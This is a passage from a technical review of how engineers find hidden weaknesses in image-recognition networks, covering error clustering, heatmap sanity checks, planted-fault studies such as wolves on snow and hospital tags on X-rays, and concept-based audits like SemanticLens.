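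The paper's results for the altered images are also inconsistent. For the pipeline that combines HUDD's heatmaps, UMAP and DBSCAN, a summary table lists a purity of 99% for the gaze, eye-closure and head-pose networks, but the detailed results list 69.6%, 58.7% and 68.3%. The detailed figures are more likely to be correct because they match the paper's discussion. If the summary table were correct, heatmaps would be almost as good as image features.

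The two measures also don't penalise a pipeline for splitting one cause into many small groups. A group of two blurred images has a purity of 100% and is enough to cover blur. The recommended pipeline produced 174 groups for the 28 scenarios it covered, about six for each. A pipeline with k-means, which divides the images into a chosen number of groups, produced 19 groups for 17 scenarios.

Attaoui and colleagues estimate that an engineer using the recommended pipeline saves 91% of the work of viewing every image. They count viewing a whole group, shown as a short animation, as viewing one image. An engineer who instead looked at five images in each of the 174 groups would view up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, and the saving would be closer to 56%. The saving would be larger in a test with many thousands of errors, provided that the number of groups grew more slowly than the number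 of errors.

Rare causes remain hard to find. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often each alteration occurred. The recommended pipeline covered every scenario that made up more than 18% of a network's failing images, but only 85% of the less common ones. No pipeline did well on scenarios that made up less than 5%. DBSCAN tends to discard such images as noise because they have too few neighbours. An engineer should therefore look through the discarded images, since a rare cause can still be dangerous.

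### From a group of errors to a tested hypothesis

Even in a pure group, the shared feature may not have caused the errors. For example, 80% of the drivers in a group of errors may wear glasses simply because 80% of the drivers in the whole test set do. HUDD and SAFE sort only the failing images, so the engineer has to compare them separately with images that the network handled correctly.

ScrutinAI, a tool that Haedecke, Mock and Akila presented in 2022, supports such comparisons. It shows a network's inputs and outputs next to interactive plots, and the analyst can filter the results with text queries on scene descriptions. In a case study on pedestrian detection, the three researchers demonstrated how an analyst who suspects that the network does worse on certain pedestrians can select them and check.

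Suppose an analyst suspects that dark clothing causes a detector to miss pedestrians. In this invented example, the detector misses 30% of pedestrians in dark clothes and 10% of the others. When the analyst compares only people within 20 metres of the car, the rates are 9% and 8%. Most of the original difference came from distance, because the people in dark clothes happened to be further away. Adding pictures of dark coats to the training data would have addressed the wrong problem.

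This approach depends on the analyst's ideas and on the scene descriptions. If nobody has recorded what the pedestrians are wearing, the analyst cannot filter by clothing. Simulated images help here because the program that draws a scene can also describe it. The analyst could also get new ideas from the groups that HUDD or SAFE produces, then use a tool like ScrutinAI to test them against the images that the network handled correctly.

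Developers could also automate part of the inspection. In *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (2021), Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues showed Grad-CAM heatmaps for an image recognition model designed for a pedestrian underpass. They proposed adding an automatic heatmap check to the pipeline that trains and tests each new version of a model. The check would raise an alarm if a model responded to parts of the picture that should not matter. Their demonstration shows that heatmaps can help people understand such a model, but they did not measure how many faults the proposed check would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

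A simple version might require that most of the heatmap lies inside the box around the person. This is difficult for small pedestrians because Grad-CAM's cells are often 32 pixels wide. A person 50 pixels tall and 20 pixels wide fits into two cells, one above the other. The box covers only about half of the two cells' area, so even if the network used nothing but the person, about half of the heatmap could lie outside the box and trigger the alarm. A looser limit would avoid this but also let through a model that relied partly on the pavement.

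### Describing the errors in words

With the methods so far, a person must work out what a group of images has in common. The Luxembourg group automated this step for simulated scenes with SEDE, which Attaoui and colleagues summarise. SEDE starts with HUDD's groups of real failing images and searches for simulator settings that produce similar pictures. A rule-learning program then turns the settings into conditions, which might be "head angle above 60 degrees" for a group of heads turned far to one side. An engineer can test such a condition by generating more pictures that meet it, but only if the simulator has a setting for that property. The eye simulator had no setting for thin, almond-shaped eyes, which were common to some of HUDD's unexplained groups.

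Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, can describe ordinary photographs in this way without a simulator. *HiBug2* (2025) generates visual attributes that suit the task and searches their combinations for groups of images on which a model often fails. For a pedestrian detector, such a group might be "night, partly hidden, carrying an umbrella". A phrase is more useful than a folder of pictures in that a developer can search for new images that match it and measure the error rate on them.

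That measurement is still necessary because a vision-language model may mention the umbrella, which is easy to name, when the real cause is the low contrast between a coat and the wall behind it. The model can also describe the pictures incorrectly, and its weaknesses may overlap with those of the tested network. If both often miss people in the dark, the description may leave out the people that the detector missed.

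### Weaknesses that no test triggered

HUDD and SAFE can sort only the errors that a test has produced. If no test image shows a wheelchair, there will be no group of missed wheelchair users, however good the features and clustering are. Both methods also miss weaknesses that lead to correct answers, such as the reliance on the horse caption. Spectral relevance analysis can detect these because it includes correctly classified images.

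Retraining does not close this gap, because SAFE selects new images close to the known groups of errors. Attaoui and colleagues state that it leaves out images that fail for causes absent from the test set. They accept this because they assume the test set represents the real world. Suppose a team collects 10,000 new street photographs, and ten of them show wheelchair users whom the detector would miss. SAFE would probably select images similar to the known errors instead of these ten, so nobody would label them or notice the problem. The team could reduce this risk by also labelling some of the new images at random, or by prioritising those far from every known group.

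## Planted faults as a test of the visualisations

Heatmaps and clustering have uncovered real faults, but nobody knows how many others they missed in the same networks. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault. They train a network to rely on something it should not, such as a tag in the corner of the picture, and check whether people or a scoring rule can detect the fault from the visualisations. Anders and colleagues did this on a small scale with their coloured digits, and the method missed the fault in the network for the digit 8.

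### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. To build the classifier, they fitted a simple formula to features from an early layer of an existing CNN rather than training a CNN for the task.

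Their explanation method, LIME, divides a picture into segments and runs the classifier on many copies with some segments hidden. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's score from the segments still visible, and shows the segments with the largest weights.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels. The classifier labelled eight correctly, but it labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions again.

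| | Before the explanations | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some of the 13 additional students might have noticed the snow anyway. The task was also fairly easy, since two of the ten pictures broke the pattern and 12 students had already suspected the snow.

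A later husky and wolf study did have a control group, which saw maps that did not depend on the classifier. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), every heatmap method in that study helped people more than the control maps did. This makes it less likely that the heatmaps helped only because people try harder when they get any explanation.

### Heatmaps of a network with random weights

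A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this with a drastic fault, destroying what the network had learned. If the heatmap stays the same afterwards, it cannot depend on anything the network learned.

They did this in two ways. In the first, they replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmap with the original after each step. For Inception v3, a large CNN trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

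Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The heatmaps from the two failed methods hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

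Two other methods gave a mixed result. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Random weights scrambled the signs of these maps, but the bird in the picture remained recognisable. A made-up image of four pixels, with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, shows why. It has a black background on the left and an object on the right.

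| | Gradients | Gradient times pixel value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | 2, −1, 3, −2 | 0, 0, 3, −2 |
| Random network | −1, 2, −2, 3 | 0, 0, −2, 3 |

If the software displays only the size of each value, both maps in the last column are dark on the left and bright on the right. The viewer sees the object in both because of the pixel values.

The result matters for LRP, the method that revealed the horse caption, because LRP's basic rule gives the same map as multiplying gradient by input in a network with only ReLU activations and no bias terms. The discovery of the caption still stands, since Bach and colleagues confirmed it by editing the caption out. But the result is a reason to distrust an LRP heatmap that merely outlines the object.

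*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the random-weights check depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, the heatmaps of a trained and a random network may both mark it because there is nothing else to mark. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each trained network's heatmaps marked the object it had to name and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check, so the 2018 result alone is not a good reason to reject the method.

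*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both checks to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights check to a new image classifier. The 2025 paper takes the low similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong, because a pattern of dots computed from the weights by an arbitrary formula would also change when the weights did. Passing the check rules out one way a heatmap can be useless, but it does not establish that the heatmap is right.

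### Planted backgrounds and quality testers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults that a developer might encounter. They compared up to 17 heatmap methods, including LIME and several versions of LRP.

| Planted fault | How they planted it | What the heatmaps looked like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious background | All birds on sky, all dogs in a bamboo forest | Most marked the background |
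| Wrong labels | 10% of the training labels flipped | Much the same as with correct labels |
| Lost weights | Random weights, from the output layer down | Unchanged for several methods while only the upper layers were random |
| Unfamiliar input | Pictures of clothing given to networks trained for other tasks | Often similar to those of a network trained on clothing |

The spurious background matters most here. To confirm that the network had learned it, the researchers tested the network on backgrounds without animals, and it still gave the associated answer 97% of the time. They then scored each heatmap by its structural similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map. For two small patches $a$ and $b$ at the same position in the two maps, SSIM is

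$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The score for the whole map is the average over all patches, and identical maps score 1.

The scores depended heavily on which of two ideal maps was used. The first puts all relevance on the background and none on the animal. Against it, 13 of the 15 methods in the published table scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second weights the first by the method's own heatmap of the empty background. Against it, every method scored at least 0.78, and the best was VarGrad at 0.98, although it was one of the two that scored below 0.08 against the first map. The second score therefore seems to measure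 mainly whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal in front of it. Despite VarGrad's high second score, a viewer might not recognise from its map that the background was responsible.

The researchers also asked 54 people, most of them with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog classifiers. In the faulty classifier's training images, each breed had its own background, for example a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs. The testers saw photographs, predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The average ratings were:

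| Heatmap method | Normal classifier | Classifier that relied on backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heatmaps and rely mainly on the predicted labels. That fits the results for the classifiers with shuffled labels or lost weights, whose answers were visibly wrong, but it fits less well for the classifier that relied on backgrounds. The testers saw dogs on the backgrounds this classifier had learned, so it probably named most of the breeds correctly, and the predicted labels gave them little reason to reject it. Their ratings still fell by more than 1.5 points with two of the three methods, and most testers said that the heatmap did not mark the part they expected.

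The repeated backgrounds may have caused some of that fall by looking suspicious even without heatmaps, and the study had no group without heatmaps to check this. Ratings also depended heavily on the heatmap method, and testers with integrated gradients rated the faulty classifier slightly higher than the normal one.

### Faults that the examiner does not know about

Testers in the 2020 study could plainly see the faulty backgrounds, but a developer looking for an unknown insufficiency may not have such a visible clue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They ask whether explanations would alert her to this reliance.

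One of their experiments used X-rays of hands, which a network had to sort into five age groups. The researchers pasted a tag with the letters "MGH" on every training image from the group just before puberty. To confirm that the network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had placed in other groups and measured how often the answer changed:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with tag}) = \text{pre-puberty} \;\big|\; f(x) \neq \text{pre-puberty}\big)$$

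Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$. The researchers counted a network as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every group and every planted feature. The other planted features were vertical stripes and a blurred background. The researchers repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and dog photographs.

They again used SSIM, for three comparisons that matter here:

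- *Known fault.* How closely does the faulty network's heatmap of a tagged image match an ideal map that marks only the tag? A high score is good.
- *Unknown fault.* How similar are the heatmaps of the faulty and the normal network on images without the tag? A high score is bad, because an examiner would notice nothing unusual.
- *False alarm.* How closely does the normal network's heatmap of a tagged image match the ideal map for the faulty one? A high score is bad, because the heatmap marks a tag that the network does not use.

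The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Heatmap method | Known tag | Known blur | Unknown tag | False alarm, tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can confirm reliance on a visible feature that the examiner already suspects, but cannot reliably reveal one that she does not. For the blur, they did poorly even when the feature was known. (An appendix table appears to give the same comparison for the blur with much higher scores, from 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

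The "unknown tag" column supports the conclusion less clearly than the paper suggests. By the paper's own rule of thumb, a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity, so with three of the four methods, the faulty network's heatmaps looked quite different from the normal network's even without a tag in the picture. Only guided backpropagation gave similar heatmaps for the two networks.

A difference of this kind may not help the engineer, who has one network and no normal version to compare it with. The difference may not even come from the fault, because two normal networks that started training from different random weights could also have different heatmaps. The paper does not report how similar those would be. A direct reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation, and argues in its subtitle that some of them "may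 be effective" for unknown spurious correlations. Even if the maps contain enough information to separate faulty networks from normal ones, a person looking at one network's maps must still be able to recognise that information.

The false alarms are a more serious problem. For gradient saliency on the dog photographs, the normal network's maps matched the ideal "tag only" map with a score of 0.76, while the faulty network's maps scored 0.71. An examiner who took a bright tag as proof of reliance would therefore flag the normal network about as readily as the faulty one. The normal network's high score may come partly from SSIM itself, which gives two blank patches a similarity of exactly 1. A completely dark heatmap would therefore score about 0.95 against an ideal map in which the tag takes up 5% of the picture. Either way, the score alone cannot establish that a heatmap has exposed the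 fault. A far better test is to add the tag to other images and count the changed answers, as the researchers did to verify their planted fault.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features and told the other nothing. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, they tried TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the examiner supplies, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a particular answer. A control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

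| What people saw | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation brought the faulty classifier's median rating below the middle of the scale. Heatmaps lowered the median from 4 to 3, but a 3 means that people were undecided, and a company might well sell a classifier that its testers were undecided about. The warning did not lower the rating for people with heatmaps. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier.

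Influence functions got a 3 in every column, so people did not distinguish the faulty classifier from the normal one at all. The method still carries information. In a small trial in 2020, Adebayo and colleagues had found that for a picture with a planted background, 91% of the most influential training images also had one. But to spot the fault this way, someone has to choose such a picture and then notice what the training images have in common.

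### Two meanings of "unknown"

These experiments combine two situations that a developer should keep apart. In the SSIM comparison for unknown faults, the images don't contain the tag, while in the experiment with people, the examiner doesn't know about it. The first situation is much harder to overcome, because a heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the image.

The accidental discoveries belong to the second situation. Nobody had thought of the aeroplane borders, but they were present in the photographs, where spectral relevance analysis could find them. Methods that pool the heatmaps of a whole class will at least include the images with a rare feature, whereas a person who looks at a few heatmaps may never see one. If one image in five contains the feature, as with the horse caption, ten random heatmaps will include at least one 89% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). If only one image in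 200 contains it, the chance falls to 5%.

Attaoui and colleagues recovered planted alterations, which is also good evidence for sorting many images together. But those alterations caused errors, whereas a tag in an ordinary test set helps the network reach the right answer. The recommended pipeline also did not use heatmaps, so its success does not resolve the doubts about heatmaps.

To check a suspected feature, the 2022 study recommends using images that contain it and computing the heatmap for the class that the feature favours. A heatmap for "late puberty" may leave the MGH tag dark even though the network relies on it heavily for "pre-puberty". An examiner without a suspicion would have to compute heatmaps for every class and would still need images that contain the feature.

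### Why the heatmap of a mistake can look right

With most of the planted faults so far, the network gave the right answer for the wrong reason. When the answer is wrong, a heatmap may show that the network used the right part of the image and still not explain the error. *Explaining Failure* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of goldfish that VGG-16 classified as a roundworm. Grad-CAM, LIME and three other methods all marked the fish.

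Hartley and colleagues compare the picture with the training images of its correct class instead. For each filter $n$ in the last convolutional layer, they compute

$$\alpha_n = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} \frac{\partial O}{\partial A_{ij}}\,A_{ij}$$

where $A$ is the filter's feature map, with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and $O$ is the network's output for the class. This measures how much the filter contributes to that output. Doing it for all training images gives the usual range for every combination of filter and class. The method then flags filters whose value for the misclassified picture is above 99.9% of the training values or below 99.9% of them. In the first case the picture contains something unusual for its class, and in the second it lacks something usual.

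In the goldfish picture, one filter responded far too strongly to the fish at the bottom. The training images that most activated this filter showed wheels. When the researchers blanked out that fish, VGG-16 classified the picture correctly. This confirms that the region caused the error, but it remains unclear why a response to wheels should lead to the label "roundworm".

A misclassified picture of a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, is more interesting for finding unknown insufficiencies because nobody had planted the fault. The lizard was on a red surface, and one filter responded too weakly. In the training images, that filter responded to light-coloured ground around the animal. When the researchers recoloured the surface white, the network recognised the lizard. The light-coloured ground is therefore likely a spurious feature, although one edited picture cannot show how often relying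 on it causes errors.

They also conclude more generally that most misclassified images lack expected features and do not contain distracting ones. As evidence, they average each image's deviations from the training means over all filters. This average was negative for 86.6% of VGG-16's misclassified images and 45.9% of its correctly classified ones. But within a class, the average ranks images almost exactly as the network's score for the correct class does (a correlation of 0.998). The finding is therefore nearly equivalent to misclassified images having low scores for the correct class, which is to be expected.

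Blanking out the regions behind the most unusual filter corrected 5,116 of VGG-16's errors, or about 36%, while choosing regions by ordinary gradients corrected 4,554. Both totals count an image as corrected if any of 44 settings worked. The best single setting corrected 1,459 errors, or about 10%. Hartley and colleagues did not try blanking out random regions, which would also have corrected some errors. The method also needs the correct label, so it can help explain a known error but cannot find an unknown one.

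### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults allow a controlled experiment, but they differ from most natural faults in ways that affect the result. The planted MGH tag determined the answer in over 85% of cases, whereas the watermark on the garbage trucks barely affected the network's answers on other pictures. The tag also had a fixed shape and a name, but the traces that identified a hospital were spread over most of the X-ray. Heatmaps that fail on the planted blur would probably do no better on these traces, and success with a tag is weak evidence that a heatmap would reveal them.

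The ideal map is also partly a guess, because it assumes that a network that relies on the tag ignores the hand completely. A network could follow the tag in 90% of cases and still use the bones, and a heatmap that correctly marked both would lose points. Agreement between different tests is therefore stronger evidence than a high score on one. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a known spurious correlation, following the 2020 experiments, and found that its tests of whether explanations follow the model favoured the same method as the planted fault did.

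The 2022 experiment was harder in one respect than many real searches. A network can learn a spurious feature only if the feature occurs in its training images, so a developer who has those images also has examples of the feature, even without knowing it. A company that buys a trained network and has only its own test images may have no examples, like the engineer with the knee X-rays. Asking the supplier for the training images would probably help the company more than a better heatmap.

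## Searching a network by human-understandable concepts

A heatmap shows which parts of a picture influenced a network's output, but not whether the network responded to a leg, to vertical lines or to the colour of the trousers. Other methods start from concepts that people can name and look for the corresponding activations. Schwalbe's overview, *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (2023), lists heatmaps as plausibility checks and, separately, concepts as a way to verify what a network has learned.

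Engineers express many safety requirements in everyday terms, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", but a typical detector outputs only a few classes, which don't include "eye". Gesina Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods* (Schwalbe, 2022), addresses this by reading the missing concepts from the trained detector's activations, without changing the detector. She worked on such methods at the car supplier Continental and the University of Bamberg.

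### Reading body parts from a layer

The most direct application is a rule check, which Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) describe in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*. It has four steps:

1. Collect images with labels for the concept. The researchers used MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked points on people's bodies. From these points they derived the areas of eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles.
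2. Run the images through the trained detector and record the feature maps of one layer.
3. Fit a small model that predicts from these activations whether the concept is present at each position.
4. Combine the predictions with the detector's output in a rule, and calculate for every pixel how well the rule holds.

The small model in step 3 has one weight per feature map. With $A^k_p$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at position $p$, it computes

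$$c_p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_p}}, \qquad z_p = b + \sum_k w_k A^k_p$$

The result $c_p$ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$. The model is deliberately simple because a large one could learn to recognise arms by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the detector.

The predictions matched the concept labels only roughly. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area where prediction and label overlap divided by the area that either covers. For Mask R-CNN, the larger of two detectors in the study, it ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes, even with the best threshold for each concept. For EfficientDet D1, it ranged from 0.14 for ankles to 0.34 for eyes. A low value for wrists may reflect coarse feature maps, the small size of wrists and labels made from single points, rather than a detector that ignores wrists.

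### A rule violation in numbers

The rule was that heads and limbs belong to a person. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, with a truth value between 0 and 1. One of the versions that Schwalbe and colleagues tested uses

$$a \text{ or } b = a + b - ab, \qquad a \text{ implies } b = 1 - a + ab$$

In an invented example, a man stands behind a parked car with only his head and one arm visible. At a pixel on his arm, the concept models give 0.9 for "arm", 0.2 for "wrist" and 0 for the other parts. The value for "body part" is then 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92. The detector's only candidate box there has a person score of 0.1. The rule's truth value is 1 − 0.92 + 0.092 = 0.17, so the alarm is 0.83. With a person score of 0.9, the alarm would be only 0.09.

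Ordinary logic needs a threshold. If it were 0.5, for example, a body-part value of 0.51 with a person score of 0.49 would count as a full violation, while the fuzzy version gives an alarm of 0.26.

A pixel of empty road satisfies the rule automatically, because only a pixel showing a body part can violate it. The average truth value over the test set was therefore high for both detectors, between 0.975 and 0.994. This average can help to compare two networks, but a value of 0.99 does not mean that a detector finds 99% of people.

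### How well the alarms predicted missed people

To judge a whole image, the researchers averaged the alarm over every 33-by-33-pixel window, about the height of a typical head, and took the highest average. They counted an image as faulty if people the detector missed filled at least half of any such window. The table gives the range across six versions of the logic. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of faulty images that the alarm finds, in one score, and the table uses the best threshold for each version.

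| Detector | AUC, pixels | AUC, images | Best F1, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.829–0.834 | 0.619–0.632 | 0.455–0.466 |
| EfficientDet D1 | 0.840–0.847 | 0.671–0.696 | 0.749–0.755 |

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of detection errors, but the image results are weaker than that suggests. They report that 27.7% of the images were faulty, which fits the scores for Mask R-CNN. At that rate, an alarm that sounded on every image would have a precision of 27.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.43, only slightly below the best result.

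For EfficientDet, the share of faulty images must have been higher than 27.7%. The researchers report finding at least 98% of the faulty images with a precision of at least 60%. At a share of 27.7%, that would require an AUC of at least 0.73, but the highest was 0.696. The scores fit a share of roughly 58%, and flagging every image would then be almost as precise. The strict setting is more useful because at least 95% of the images it flagged were faulty. It found only about a tenth of all faulty images, but that could be enough for a developer who wants examples to study and not a complete count.

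The reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, is meant to find the detector's false alarms. It might flag a lamppost reported as a person, but probably not the statues in the eight driving videos, which had heads and limbs. Very few predictions were false alarms under the study's definition (1.60% for Mask R-CNN and 0.03% for EfficientDet), and the best F1 was 0.251.

The researchers also examined the images that most violated the first rule. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people who were visually divided by an object, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. The rule did not mention any of these patterns, so testing a network against chosen concepts can also reveal weaknesses that nobody specified in advance. The researchers suggest adding images of people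 divided by obstacles to the training data, but they did not test this.

The rule can only flag people whom the network has partly recognised. If a wheelchair user's arms and legs can't be detected from the chosen layer, the rule isn't violated and the person isn't flagged. Testing for wheelchairs directly would require someone to think of them and collect labelled examples. The concept model can also cause false alarms, for instance by mistaking a branch for an arm.

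### An index of every component

SemanticLens reverses the order. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, first describe all the components of a layer and only then compare them with concepts. In a CNN, a component is one feature map, which they call a neuron. Most of the researchers work at Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in Berlin, and Fraunhofer HHI dates the journal version to August 2025. The method works as follows:

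1. For each component, find the images in a collection that activate it most, usually 30.
2. Crop each image to the region that caused the response, using a version of LRP for single components.
3. Pass the crops to a vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns pictures and texts into vectors. Because its training used pictures with captions, a picture and a fitting description get similar vectors. The average vector of the crops represents the component.
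4. Compare this vector with the vectors of words or phrases.
5. Calculate how relevant the component is to the network's score for a class, again with LRP.

For component $k$ with average vector $\vartheta_k$, a text with vector $v_t$ and an empty text with vector $v_0$, the alignment is

$$a_k(t) = \cos(\vartheta_k, v_t) - \cos(\vartheta_k, v_0)$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose a component has a cosine of 0.31 with "palm tree", 0.22 with "curved horns" and 0.25 with the empty text. Its alignment is 0.06 with palm trees and −0.03 with horns, so the palm tree is the better description.

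An auditor can type "watermark" and get the components that match best. For a full audit, the auditor lists valid and spurious concepts for a class, and the software assigns each relevant component to the closest concept. A person then inspects the components that match nothing on either list. These matter most for finding unknown insufficiencies, because they can represent concepts the auditor never thought of.

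### Oxen, carts and palm trees

Dreyer and colleagues audited ResNet50v2, a CNN trained on ImageNet. A search for "person" returned one component for hijabs and another for people with dark skin. The network also used the dark-skin component to recognise steel drums.

For the class "ox", they first compared the components with more than 50 terms, including horns, hooves, ploughing and grass. Three relevant components matched none of these terms, and their image crops appeared to show an Indian person, palm trees and watermarks. These occur in many of ImageNet's ox photographs, for example where a farmer ploughs a field. The palm tree component was also relevant to thatched roofs and swimming trunks.

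The researchers then tested whether these features affect the network's ox score. They generated pictures that contained the features but no ox, and compared their scores with those of real ox photographs. With one feature per picture, the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. When the pictures combined features, showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for more than half of them.

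This is good evidence that the background contributes, although a class can rank among the top five of 1,000 without being the network's answer. An image generator may also add an ox when asked for a cart, so a person should check the pictures. A comparison with VGG-16 makes the result more convincing. SemanticLens had found palm tree components only in ResNet50v2, and palm trees raised the ox score much more in ResNet50v2 than in VGG-16.

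Dreyer and colleagues repeated the component analysis for 26 other classes. In every class, some relevant components matched spurious or background features, such as snow for shovels and children for screwdrivers. But the result depends on the lists of valid concepts. The list for red foxes includes "running through snow", so snow would count as valid evidence for foxes, even though it was treated as spurious for shovels and misled the wolf and husky classifier. The researchers leave the question of how well their alignment scores predict actual errors to future work.

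A search without a match can be informative too. No component matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, and the researchers suggest that more training images might help. The network could still recognise these breeds by a combination of components, so a developer should test it on photographs of them before adding training images.

### Rulers and plasters in skin photographs

The second audit examined a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a large diameter and changes over time. Dreyer and colleagues turned these signs into search terms and added terms for spurious features, such as hairs, rulers and plasters. They used a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions, because a general model has learned little about them.

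Some components matched diagnostic signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others responded to a measuring scale, a blue plaster or red skin. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "other", and the scale counted slightly more towards melanoma. As with the horse captions, ordinary testing could not show whether a plaster would make the network miss a melanoma, because the test set contained no melanomas with plasters or red skin.

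The researchers tried switching off 40 of the 512 components in the second-to-last layer. Separately, they tried removing the affected training images and retraining the network with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints added at random. Both remedies slightly improved accuracy on images without such artefacts, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

The researchers then pasted plasters and rulers from real photographs into clean test images, or gave the whole image a red tint. Retraining greatly reduced the effect of all three. Switching off the components helped only a little, and the red tint still lowered accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. The remaining components evidently carried much of the same information, so the fault was not confined to the 40 suspicious components.

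The red tint also changed the answers in an unexpected direction. If red skin counts towards "other", a red tint should help the network classify lesions in that class correctly. But the tint covers the lesion as well as the surrounding skin, and may have disturbed the colours the network uses to recognise melanoma. In that case, the test does not measure reliance on red skin alone.

### Where the index can mislead

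A component often responds to several things. One component in an older ResNet50 responded to a spotted texture found on both burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers. If half of a component's crops show burritos and half show dogs, the average vector lies between the two and may match neither description well. Dreyer and colleagues describe component 179 of ResNet50v2 as responding to long fur in one passage and to an Indian person in another. This may be a mistake, or the component may respond to both.

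One way to measure the problem is to divide a component's crops into two groups and compare the groups' average vectors. In tests with people recruited online, this measure and two related ones agreed fairly well with human judgement (correlations above 0.74). But all three use only the component's strongest responses. A component might respond most strongly to horns and still contribute to many decisions through weaker responses to fences.

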